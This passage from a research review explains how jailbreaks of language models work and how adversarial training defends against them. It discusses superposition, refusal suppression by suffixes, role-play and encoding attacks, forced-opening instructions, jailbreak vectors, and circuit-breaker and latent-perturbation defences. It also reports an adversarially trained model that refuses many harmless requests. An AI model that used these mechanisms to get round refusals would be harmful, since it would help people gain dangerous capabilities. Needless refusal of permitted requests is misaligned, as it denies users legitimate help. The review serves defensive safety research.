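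Attacked images also activated more of the autoencoder's features than clean ones, with an average of 351 against 126 in the last stage of the network. We would expect this if attacks work by combining many small overlaps. But attacked images are unusual, and an autoencoder may need more features to describe any unusual input.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) found a less consistent pattern in real image networks, most of them small. They estimated how many features a layer uses by measuring how evenly activity is spread across an autoencoder's dictionary. Adversarial training increased this number by up to 100% on two-class tasks and cut it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. Gorton and Lewis's ResNet-18 results may fit this pattern, since they come from a small network and a task with many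 classes.

Networks can therefore become more robust while using more features, which counts against superposition as a complete explanation. Interference could still play a part, because a network could store more features but arrange them so that their overlaps do less damage. Gorton and Lewis suspected that arrangement matters too, because their robust toy networks were often more robust than the level of superposition would suggest.

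Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network discard non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack. Elimadi used the same kind of toy network, with 30 features scaled to be large to represent robust ones and 70 scaled to be small to represent non-robust ones. At all four levels of sparsity tested, adversarial training removed exactly the 70 small features. At two of those levels, ordinary training removed none.

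The set-up makes this result likely. The permitted attack was several times larger than the maximum value of a small feature, so it could easily overwhelm any such feature. The network also had to reconstruct its input instead of predicting a label, so the definition of "non-robust" used by Ilyas and colleagues, useful for prediction but brittle, does not apply here. Still, Elimadi's proposal suggests a different reading of the ResNet-18 result. If adversarial training removes brittle features, it may reduce superposition as a by-product, and superposition need not have caused the vulnerability.

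### How to tell the two causes apart

According to the feature account, an attack towards "cat" adds patterns that correlate with cats. If superposition is the cause, the attack may instead add patterns unrelated to cats, which affect the classification only because the network stores them in directions that overlap with the ones it uses for cats.

Existing experiments include a clear case of each cause without the other. Stevinson and colleagues used an artificial task with no brittle but useful features, and the vulnerability came from overlap between features. The invented example of the spot and the background pixels has only two features, and the attack would work just as well if each had its own dimension. Neither cause is necessary for vulnerability, and Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient.

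The learnability test separates them only partly. In the example with three classes, if an attacker changes only c and labels the results A, a new network would learn to treat evidence for C as a sign of A, which wouldn't help on clean inputs. But the best attack also raises a and lowers b, so a new network could learn something true from it, even though about half of its effect comes through C. Gorton and Lewis similarly suggest that the original learnability result arises because attacks contain interfering combinations of useful features.

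A better experiment would divide each perturbation into features that predict the target in ordinary data and features that do not. Researchers would then test how well each part fools the original network and how much a new network learns from it. If the feature account is right, the predictive part should cause most of the original network's errors. If interference is the main cause, the other part should fool the original network, but a new network should learn nothing useful from it. Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations behave like this second part, and they could result from interference specific to how one network arranges its features.

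Researchers could run this experiment now on artificial data that contain both kinds of feature, widening the network to see which attacks still work. The experiment is harder in real networks because their features don't overlap arbitrarily. Stevinson and colleagues found that similar-looking classes, such as cats and dogs, tend to have similar directions. A dog feature that interferes with "cat" may also be weak evidence of a cat, in which case the two accounts describe the same attack.

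### Few tests on language models

Superposition could explain how jailbreak suffixes stop refusals and why they can look like gibberish. Suppose a suffix activates 40 unrelated features, each with a strength of 2 and an overlap of −0.05 with the refusal direction. Together they would lower the component along that direction by 4, which could be enough to stop a refusal. Ordinary text would activate fewer such features, and their effects would mostly cancel out. The suffix would lower the component by about the same amount whatever request came before it. It could look like gibberish because its tokens would need nothing in common except a small negative overlap with the refusal direction.

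No published study seems to have changed the amount of superposition in a language model and measured whether jailbreaks become easier. The closest experiment, in *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025), measured word prediction rather than refusal. It used sparse autoencoders on two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, to find pairs of features with unrelated meanings but overlapping directions. Strengthening one feature made the model more likely to predict words associated with the other, and the effect grew with the overlap.

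Gong and colleagues then placed text that activates the overlapping features in front of prompts to larger models. When the target was place names, this text moved a relevant word into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's top 30 predictions 20.8% of the time, compared with 18.2% for random text. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 28.2% and 24.5%. The text had no clear effect for several other kinds of target.

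These shifts in the next word are small and far from a harmful answer. The features may also be more related than they seem. Gong and colleagues asked a language model which of two pairs of features was more closely related. The descriptions in both pairs were equally dissimilar, but the model chose the pair with the greater overlap 64.3% of the time. Some of the overlap may therefore reflect real associations in text, which would bring the result closer to the feature account.

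Other studies have used internal features to examine jailbreaks without testing superposition. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) examined five models under an automated attack that produces readable jailbreaks. Features that support refusal became less active only when other features suppressed them more strongly, and amplifying the suppressing features was enough to reverse refusals. This resembles interference, but a model could also have learned the suppression because it is useful. For example, signs that a request is harmless should make the model less likely to refuse it.

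*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) found that partly redundant features contribute to refusal. This redundancy is in what the features do, and it doesn't show whether their directions overlap. *NeuroBreak* (2025) discusses superposition as an obstacle to analysis, because one neuron may have several roles. Automated tools therefore struggle to locate a model's weak points, and a label for a neuron's main role may miss its other roles.

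Even if interference contributes, it cannot be the whole mechanism. A suffix also draws attention away from the request, which weakens the signal for refusal without any overlap between features. To measure what interference adds, researchers could break down the part of the push from the suffix's own tokens into the features that produce it, then check whether each feature occurs with compliant answers in ordinary training data, as a list cue might, or merely overlaps with the refusal direction. The answer would depend on how well sparse autoencoders recover a model's real features, and Shi and colleagues note that an autoencoder can score well on standard evaluations while splitting one real feature into several.

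## Do jailbreaks written in plain language fit the same account?

Many universal jailbreaks are written in ordinary sentences, such as a request that a chatbot play a character who ignores rules or give its answer in an unusual format. The same prompt can work on hundreds of harmful requests, just as a machine-found suffix can. But because a readable prompt also has meaning, it may change what the right answer is.

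As with suffixes, the feature account covers a readable prompt only if the prompt doesn't change the correct answer. Role-play usually meets this condition, since instructions for making a weapon are as dangerous in a character's voice as in the chatbot's own. Claims about the user's situation are harder to classify. Anthropic explains, in describing the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5, that whether some hacking tasks are legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing the work and with what authorisation. If a user falsely claims to be testing their own employer's network, a model that believes them and helps may have understood the request correctly. This problem doesn't arise with image perturbations, because faint noise doesn't change what the image shows.

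*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) also distinguishes jailbreaks, which bring out an ability that developers tried to restrict, from attacks on classifiers, which cause a mistake. It proposes two causes of jailbreaks, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

### Competing objectives

A chat model learns to continue text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. Some jailbreaks work by making refusal conflict with the other two. For example, a prompt may ask the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic sentence. The instruction looks harmless, and training penalises models for rejecting harmless instructions. After such an opening, a refusal would be very unusual in the text the model learned from.

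This resembles the shallow refusals that Qi and colleagues studied, but Wei and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective. Their example is the objective for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that GPT-4 built on. It rewards good answers, but it also penalises the model for moving away from its pretrained version and for getting worse at predicting pretraining text. Leaving out the last part, and writing P for the fine-tuned model and P₀ for the pretrained one, training maximises the average of

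reward(x, y) − β · log [P(y | x) / P₀(y | x)]

over the answers y that the model gives to each request x. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The model that does best on this objective has

P(y | x) proportional to P₀(y | x) · exp(reward(x, y) / β)

An invented example shows why such a model can still be vulnerable even when training has fully optimised the objective. Suppose the reward for refusing a harmful request exceeds the reward for complying by 5β, which multiplies the odds of refusal by e⁵, or about 148. If the pretrained model's odds of refusing are 1 to 4, the fine-tuned model's odds are 37 to 1, and it refuses 97% of the time. Now suppose an attacker adds an instruction that refusals rarely follow in ordinary text, so the pretrained model's odds of refusing fall to 1 to 2,000. With the same difference in reward, the fine-tuned model refuses only about 7% of the time.

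Wei and colleagues tested this idea on 32 harmful requests adapted from the developers' own safety tests. GPT-4 answered 3% of the plain requests, 22% when the prompt also asked for an enthusiastic opening, and 6% when it asked for a simple greeting instead. With a different prompt, which ruled out the usual wording of a refusal, GPT-4 answered 25% of the requests, and with the rules reversed it answered none. The content of the instruction seems to matter, not just the presence of extra text. However, the sample is small, and 22% is only seven requests.

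These results are compatible with the feature account. A harmless instruction about how to answer probably correlates with compliant answers in ordinary conversations, so it could be a non-robust feature like a list cue. In both accounts, the weakness comes from training that achieved its objective.

The accounts differ more on the remedy. Ilyas and colleagues made networks more robust by changing the training images, whereas Wei and colleagues think the root cause is probably the objective, not the dataset or the size of the model. They suggest that developers may have to build human values into pretraining. But the data still matter in the formula, because they determine P₀ and therefore which instructions make refusal unlikely.

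### Training that covers too little

Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety fine-tuning does, so a model may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues tested this with requests written in a standard computer encoding that looks like random letters and digits. GPT-4 answered 34% of the requests and Claude v1.3 answered 38%. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo seems to have been less vulnerable because it couldn't read the encoding. It answered only 3% of the requests and gave unclear replies to 91%.

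An attack that re-encodes a request need not contain any sign of compliance. It may work by removing cues, such as familiar words in plain English, that the model uses to recognise a request it should refuse. Those words are useful cues in ordinary requests and easy to remove, so they too could meet the definition of a non-robust feature. But re-encoding changes every character of the request, so it is not a small perturbation.

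The learnability test should help distinguish the two causes. A new model trained to answer encoded requests would learn little about which plain requests to answer. If the attack instead uses an instruction that normally accompanies compliant answers, a new model could learn a link between that instruction and compliance that also holds for ordinary requests.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes mismatched generalisation partly as overfitting, because safety training uses limited data and a model may learn patterns that hold only in that data. This sounds closer to the "bugs" side of the debate about images. However, Wei and colleagues don't expect larger models or more data to remove the problem on their own, since safety training would have to cover each new ability.

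### Superficial correlations

In the 2019 debate over non-robust features, some researchers argued that the feature account was a special case of an older principle. They said that models rely on superficial correlations in their training data and fail under distribution shift, when the data changes and those correlations no longer hold. On this view, an adversarial perturbation is the worst shift an attacker can produce within a size limit, while fog and blur are natural shifts.

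They pointed to networks trained on only the finest detail in photographs. These filtered images look plain grey to people, but the networks still classified half of ImageNet correctly. They also warned that protecting a model against one kind of shift can make it handle another less well. In one test, adversarial training reduced accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that small pixel changes are only a fraction of what models should withstand, and expected other kinds of change to reveal more non-robust features.

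Mismatched generalisation fits this broader principle well, as one result from Wei and colleagues illustrates. A role-play prompt that worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4 worked on none to Claude v1.3, which had probably been trained against harmful role-play. But Claude also refused a harmless request in the same role-play, so it seems to have learned to refuse the role-play itself as well as the harmful content. At least one of the other attacks still worked on Claude for each of the 32 harmful requests.

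Competing objectives fit the principle less well. A harmful request and an instruction about the opening sentence may each be familiar from training, with only the combination being rare. The principle can cover this case if a new combination counts as a shift, but then it covers almost any failure on a new input. It also doesn't predict which attacks will be universal or which will transfer. Plain-language jailbreaks can therefore reflect the same general weakness as image perturbations without exploiting the same kind of feature.

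### A correction that works across attacks

GPT-4 and Claude are closed models, so Wei and colleagues could test their explanations only by prompting the models and examining their outputs. With open models, researchers can check whether different jailbreaks affect a model's internal computations in similar ways.

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery assembled 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. They selected the types that worked on each of four models and, for each type, calculated a "jailbreak vector":

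v = average of (representation with the jailbreak − representation without it)

They took the representations from a middle layer, at the last token of the instruction. For each type, they then collected 20 successful examples that they had not used to calculate its vector. While the model processed these examples and wrote its replies, they subtracted one jailbreak vector from its activations at every token. The table gives the percentage of examples that still succeeded, averaged over all the types selected for that model.

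| Source of the vector | Vicuna-13B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen1.5-14B | MPT-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-found suffixes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
| Role-play as an amoral character | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| Request for an encyclopedia article | 13.1% | 10.0% | 0.4% | 5.7% |
| Random vector of the same length | 66.2% | 56.5% | 61.3% | 71.4% |

A vector taken from meaningless suffixes stopped every readable jailbreak in the sample on three models. Vectors from readable jailbreaks also worked on suffixes, and vectors transferred between jailbreaks that exploit competing objectives and those that exploit mismatched generalisation. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery also produced the opposite effect by adding a jailbreak vector while a model processed plain harmful requests. Models then answered between 27% and 93% of these requests, compared with at most 19% with a random vector.

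These interventions show that the vectors share something that affects refusal, but they don't show that the attacks produce it in the same way. The same is true of the push that suffixes share. A vector that increased refusal of all requests would also produce the results in the table, so it would help to know how often the same correction makes models refuse harmless requests.

The same study found a weaker representation of harm in most successful jailbreaks, which could be the shared mechanism, but jailbreaks that weakened it more weren't consistently more successful. On Qwen, one role-play prompt worked on 97% of requests while weakening it relatively little. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery suggest that the model's tendency to follow instructions may sometimes outweigh its recognition of harm, as the idea of competing objectives would predict.

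### Predictions that fail on new attacks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) found a less unified picture in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They tested 10,800 jailbreak attempts, made with 35 methods, on five open models. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict from the last token of the prompt whether an attempt would succeed. Half of the examples were successes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

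When the test examples came from the same types of attack as the training examples, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% accurate on the other two. Kirch and colleagues then repeatedly trained probes on nine of the ten most successful types and tested them on the tenth. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Ministral-8B, which had no explicit safety fine-tuning, was the exception, and the probes consistently did better on it.

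Kirch and colleagues concluded that different attacks exploit distinct, non-linear features. The probes' failure on new attacks supports "distinct" but is little evidence for "non-linear", because the non-linear probes didn't work reliably on new attacks either. The evidence for non-linearity comes mainly from another experiment, in which the researchers used the probes to change a model's activations. Changes based on one type of non-linear probe increased or reduced harmful answers more effectively than changes based on a linear one. However, the researchers also tried more settings for the non-linear method, which may explain part of its advantage.

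A simpler possible explanation for the probes' failure on new attacks is that they relied on a superficial correlation between an attack's type and its success. If one type of attack succeeds 80% of the time and another 20%, a probe can predict success with 80% accuracy just by recognising the type, without detecting anything about why an attack works. It then has no basis for predicting whether a third type will succeed, and it will do worse than guessing if that type resembles the first but usually fails. This could have happened here, because success rates varied widely between methods. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the median method succeeded 10% of the time and the best one more than 60%.

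### Do the two studies conflict?

The findings are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery compared requests with and without a jailbreak, then tested whether reversing the difference restored refusal. Kirch and colleagues compared successful attempts with failed ones, then tested whether the difference could predict success elsewhere.

Both results can hold if each jailbreak vector is the sum of a shared part and a part specific to its type. Suppose the parts are equally long, and each specific part is perpendicular to the shared part and to the other specific parts. The cosine similarity between any two jailbreak vectors is then 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery measured similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Subtracting any of these vectors would reverse the shared part's push against refusal, but a probe could still rely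 on the specific parts and fail on a new type of jailbreak.

The findings of the two studies do differ on how simple the shared part is. If one direction explained most of the success of every attack, a linear probe should have found it and transferred better between attacks than it did. But Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes cannot detect. The studies also used different models, and the exception for Ministral suggests that safety training may change how much attacks have in common.

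A more direct comparison would use the same models and attacks for both methods. Researchers could check whether the jailbreak vector from one type of attack separates successes from failures within another type. They could also remove the refusal direction from each vector and see whether what remains still stops other attacks. If it doesn't, the common mechanism may be little more than the loss of refusal.

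On present evidence, readable jailbreaks and suffixes probably share a late step in which the refusal signal becomes too weak, but this doesn't show that they contain the same features. The question is easier to study with readable jailbreaks because role-play and formatting instructions are easier to look for in public fine-tuning data than suffixes are.

### How testers define and count universal jailbreaks

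Official tests measure how hard it is to find a jailbreak, and they seldom show how it works. The UK AI Security Institute calls an attack universal if it works across a range of malicious requests to one model, which is also what "universal" means for suffixes. The institute also looks for answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, so an attack that stops the model from refusing but produces poor answers would not count.

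The institute's main measure is the time an expert needs to find such an attack. The 40-fold difference between two models came from tests of protection against biological misuse, where this time rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The first attack used a publicly known weakness, while the second needed a new jailbreak. Progress is uneven across categories. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the institute's figures as five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A jailbreak can therefore be universal within one category without being universal across all categories.

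Greater capability by itself doesn't seem to protect models much. When the UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks, capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the differences mostly to the effort developers put into safeguards. This supports Wei and colleagues' prediction that scale alone would not solve the problem.

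Anthropic is particularly concerned about universal jailbreaks because it expects a trick that works only once to be of limited use to attackers. In its 2025 safety report, it assumed that someone trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) separates minor jailbreaks, which unblock requests that are probably harmless, from narrow harmful ones and from universal ones, which unblock a whole class of harmful behaviour. The company's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks treats breadth as a matter of degree. Like the fooling rate of an image perturbation, breadth has no natural point at which an attack becomes universal.

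Some results may seem to conflict because they rely on different definitions of a universal jailbreak. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic said that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that the UK institute had taken hours to find a jailbreak that worked in single exchanges with the model, and days to extend it to longer tasks. Both statements can be true if that jailbreak unblocked too narrow a range of behaviour to count as universal.

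The reports on OpenAI's models are clearer. The institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026, according to CNAS. The security company Penligent reports that the institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's release, and that OpenAI then blocked the specific attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol later withstood FAR.AI's tests, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes a universal jailbreak that got the same model to help with cyberattacks. The article also cites research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. A model that withstands one set of tests may still be vulnerable to jailbreaks that a different search would find.

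OpenAI's published figures mostly measure the share of attacks that a model refuses. On its cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI reports 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can score well on this measure and still have a universal jailbreak. If testers try 100 prompts on each of 100 requests, and one prompt always works while the others never do, the model refuses 99% of the attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a stricter test, in which an attacker adapts to the model's replies and the model passes only if it resists every attempt. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a model would resist all of 100 attempts only about 37% of the time.

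OpenAI's results also offer some evidence that different jailbreaks have something in common. Its tests leave out the separate classifiers that screen requests and answers, so they measure the model itself, whereas the UK institute's times often reflect the whole system. Astra did better than earlier models against adaptive attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training and that differed considerably from the ones used in training. If attacks shared nothing, training against some of them should not help against others. Astra could also have improved by refusing more requests of every kind, but OpenAI found that it was less likely to refuse harmless ones.

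## Does adversarial training protect language models as it protects image classifiers?

Adversarial training has held up better than any other defence for image classifiers. It also protects language models, sometimes against attacks very different from the ones used in training. But text has no agreed equivalent of a small change to an image, so it is harder to say what the protection covers and to test it.

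### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make a network's average loss as small as possible. The loss L is high when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added an attacker to this objective:

min over θ of E[max over δ in Δ(x) of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

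As before, Δ(x) is the set of permitted changes to the image x. The inner part is the attack, a search for the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer part is the training, a search for weights that keep the loss low even after that change. If training could bring the whole expression close to zero, almost no permitted attack would work, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

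Nobody can compute the worst change exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it. With CIFAR-10 photographs, one training step worked like this:

1. Take a batch of images and add a small random change to each.
2. Work out how the loss depends on each pixel, and shift every pixel by 2/255 of its range in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel is now more than 8/255 from its original value, bring it back to that limit.
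3. Repeat until each image has had seven such shifts.
4. Adjust the network's weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, using their true labels.

Adversarial training has to recompute the attack for each batch because the network has changed. In the invented example of the spot and the 10,000 background pixels, the attack moves the background sum from 2y to −3y. A classifier trained on a fixed set of these attacked images learns to treat the background as evidence for the opposite label, so it is right on nearly all of the attacked images but only about 28% of clean ones. If the attacker instead responds to every change in the classifier, any reliance on the background does more harm than good, because the attacker can always make the background indicate the wrong label. The best classifier then uses only the spot, and it is right on 97.7% of clean images and 97.4% of attacked ones,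 compared with 99.8% and 23% for the ordinary classifier.

Mądry and colleagues saw something similar in real networks. When they trained networks on large image changes computed in a single step, the attacks were so uniform that the networks overfitted to them. These networks did poorly on clean images and had no resistance to attacks computed in several steps.

### Protection within a limit

The full method produced a network that correctly classified 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images, and 45.8% when Mądry and colleagues attacked it with changes of up to 8/255. An ordinary network of the same design reached 95.2% on clean images. The method worked much better on handwritten digits, where accuracy was 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under attack. It also needed large networks, since small ones trained against strong attacks gave every image the same label.

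Image classifiers are still far from robust. The adversarially trained network that Crawford and colleagues tested in 2026 misclassified more than a third of CIFAR-10 photographs at the same limit. Universal perturbations also still work against CLIP encoders.

The protection also depends heavily on the changes used in training. The network that Crawford and colleagues tested failed on most images once they doubled the limit. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that training with a limit on each pixel gives only partial protection against attacks with a different limit, such as one on Euclidean length. Adversarial training can also make a network worse at handling other changes, as it did for photographs with added fog.

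### Training against universal perturbations

Adversarial training works better against universal perturbations than against image-specific ones. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, begin with an inequality:

max over δ of E[L(θ, x + δ, y)] ≤ E[max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

A universal attack must use one perturbation for all images, whereas a per-image attack can use a different one for each. The per-image attack is at least as strong, because it could still use the same perturbation every time. Ordinary adversarial training uses per-image attacks, so it also limits universal perturbations, but it trains the network against a stronger attack than necessary, which can reduce accuracy.

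Mummadi and colleagues instead divided each training batch into groups and computed one perturbation for each group. They called this shared adversarial training. They measured robustness by looking for the smallest universal perturbation that made a network misclassify 75% of images. The last column gives that perturbation's largest change to any pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Images | Training | Accuracy on clean images | Perturbation needed |
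|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 93.3% | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shared adversarial | No loss | 22.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shared adversarial | 90% | 44.1 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Ordinary | 77.6% | 8.4 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Shared adversarial | No loss | 15.0 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Shared adversarial | 72.7% | 25.6 |

These figures are upper bounds, since a better search might find a smaller perturbation. Training with shared perturbations took no longer than ordinary adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training also did well on CIFAR-10. At the same clean accuracy, its figures were only about 5 lower.

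The perturbations that still worked were large enough for people to see. Mummadi and colleagues also attacked a network that labels every pixel of a street photograph as road, car, building and so on. They looked for a single perturbation that would make the network label every photograph as if it showed one chosen street. The size needed rose from 19.9 for the ordinary network to 62.5 after ordinary adversarial training and 111.7 after shared adversarial training. The largest perturbation showed clear patterns from the chosen street and dominated the photograph underneath.

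Shared training did worse than ordinary adversarial training against image-specific perturbations. Mummadi and colleagues suggest that an image-specific perturbation can both add signs of the target and erase parts of the picture, such as the edges of a windowsill. A universal perturbation can't erase details that differ from one picture to the next, so it has to add signs of the target. Once training has made the network insensitive to faint signs, only strong and recognisable ones work.

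### Defences that only looked strong

Many other image defences failed once attackers adapted to them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018. Seven of them interfered with the gradient, which shows how changes to an image would raise the loss. Most attacks follow the gradient, so they failed against these defences even though the networks would still misclassify slightly altered images. Athalye and colleagues designed attacks to suit each defence, and defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training did not interfere with the gradient, and its accuracy under attack held at 47%.

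They also listed signs that a test is too weak. One is an attack that sometimes fails even with no limit on the size of the change. Such an attack could replace the picture entirely, so its failure must come from how it searches and is not evidence that the defence works.

### Training on searched suffixes

The most direct way to adapt adversarial training to language models is to search for jailbreak suffixes during training and teach the model to refuse harmful requests that include them. Early attempts showed little benefit, partly because the search is slow. Finding one suffix for a model with 7 billion parameters took about 20 minutes on a powerful graphics processor.

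In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) reduced the computation needed for adversarial training by keeping a pool of 180 requests with suffixes. At each training step, they picked eight requests and briefly updated their suffixes against the current model instead of searching for new ones from scratch. They then adjusted the model to make a standard refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely, and included ordinary conversations to preserve its other abilities. Training took 16 hours on eight processors.

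New suffixes succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the resulting model, R2D2, compared with 31.8% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The improvement was smaller for attacks unlike the training suffixes, such as PAIR, in which another language model writes a readable jailbreak and revises it based on the target's replies.

R2D2 lost more of its general ability than the first test suggested. Mazeika and colleagues compared its score of 6.0 on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten, with 6.5 for a version of Mistral-7B. But they had trained R2D2 by adapting the recipe for Zephyr-7B, which makes Zephyr the closer comparison. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) measured 7.28 for Zephyr, about 1.5 points higher than the 5.74 they measured for R2D2.

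They also found that R2D2 answered only 42.5% of a set of harmless requests, while Zephyr answered all of them. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but would tell one if asked more politely. Harmful requests in the training data tend to be blunt commands, so R2D2 had apparently learned to treat that style as a sign of harm. The style is a non-robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, because it predicts refusal in the training data but a simple rewording removes it. But R2D2 had learned more than this cue, since it answered only 12.5% of harmful requests phrased politely, compared with 52.5% for Zephyr.

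### Training on perturbed embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the search through text by perturbing embeddings. Unlike tokens, embeddings can change gradually, as pixels do. The researchers perturbed the embeddings of a harmful request to make a harmful answer more likely, kept each perturbation within a fixed length, and trained the model to refuse. Updating the model on one batch took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,568 seconds for R2D2, and the whole training used at least 299 times less computation.

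They tested the models with real text. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, how many harmless requests the models answered, and their MT-Bench scores. The "preference" version compares the model's preference for the safe answer with the original model's, and does not need ordinary conversations.

| Model | Suffixes | PAIR | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 75% | 87.5% | 100% | 7.28 |
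| R2D2 | 0% | 60% | 42.5% | 5.74 |
| Zephyr-7B, perturbed embeddings | 5% | 10% | 99% | 5.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% | 90% | 100% | 6.74 |
| Mistral-7B, perturbed embeddings | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100% | 5.81 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 25% | 40% | 97.5% | 8.14 |
| Phi-3-Mini, perturbed embeddings | 5% | 40% | 65% | 7.39 |
| Phi-3-Mini, perturbed embeddings, preference version | 0% | 0% | 90% | 7.53 |

The method greatly reduced the success of suffixes on every model. Its effect on PAIR varied much more. It lowered PAIR's success rate by 77.5 points on Zephyr but not at all on one version of Phi-3. All the trained models lost some conversational ability, and some refused too many harmless requests. When Xhonneux and colleagues repeated the preference training without perturbations, suffixes worked about as well as they had before training, so the protection came from the perturbations.

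It is surprising that this training works against text at all. For the models with 7 billion parameters, no perturbation was longer than 7.5% of the average embedding's length. Swapping one embedding of average length for another perpendicular to it is a change of about 141% of that length. The perturbations therefore probably never came close to turning one word into another, and they added no suffix. With images, the test attacks usually come from the same set as the training attacks. Here the model had to generalise from tiny changes in the request's embeddings to whole new strings of text.

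*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers a partial explanation. For a simplified transformer, Fu and Wang proved an upper limit on the error an attack can cause, and this limit falls as training allows larger perturbations of the embeddings. They also linked robustness to the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches different directions when it converts tokens into vectors. A training method based on this result gave real models a better balance between robustness and usefulness.

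### Training on perturbed activations

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) perturbed the model's internal activations at four layers spread through the network. Deeper layers encode more abstract features, so the researchers hoped this would act on whatever produces harmful answers and not just on the wording of a request. As in the previous method, the perturbations pushed the model towards a harmful answer, and the training taught it to refuse.

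They combined this with perturbed embeddings and with ordinary training on examples of refusal. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, where MMLU is a broad test of knowledge:

| Added training | Suffixes | PAIR | Attacker supplies the start of the reply | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 8.9% | 48.8% | 63.8% |
| Refusal examples | 3.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% | 63.9% |
| Refusal examples and perturbations | 0.9% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 61.3% |

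Most of the improvement against suffixes came from the refusal examples, which involved no attacks. This differs from the result of Xhonneux and colleagues, who used a different training objective. The perturbations made a clearer difference against PAIR, which succeeded slightly more often after training on the refusal examples alone. The final model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, but its MMLU score fell by 2.5 points. The training took nine times as much computation as training on refusal examples alone, but less than 1/700 as much as R2D2's method.

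Sheshadri and colleagues had to choose the harmful answers in advance, and a fixed set of answers may not cover everything that jailbreaks produce. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) trains without them and reports that the training then covers a wider range of harmful behaviour without making the model less useful.

### Rerouting harmful representations

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models without simulating any attacks. They reasoned that all jailbreaks have to end in harmful text, however they begin, so a defence can act on the model's representation of that text. If h is the original model's representation and h′ is the new model's, the training reduces

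max(0, h · h′ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖))

on harmful text. This is the cosine between the two representations, cut off at zero, so the training stops pushing once they are perpendicular. On harmless text, it reduces the distance ‖h − h′‖, so that the model keeps working as before. If an attack does get past the model's refusal, the internal state that would have continued the harmful answer is no longer there, and the model tends to produce a refusal or nonsense.

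The table compares attack success rates for a version of Mistral-7B with and without circuit breakers, and for R2D2.

| Attack | Mistral-7B | R2D2 | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffixes | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the reply | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Embeddings perturbed without limit | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% |
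| Average over nine attacks and plain requests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |

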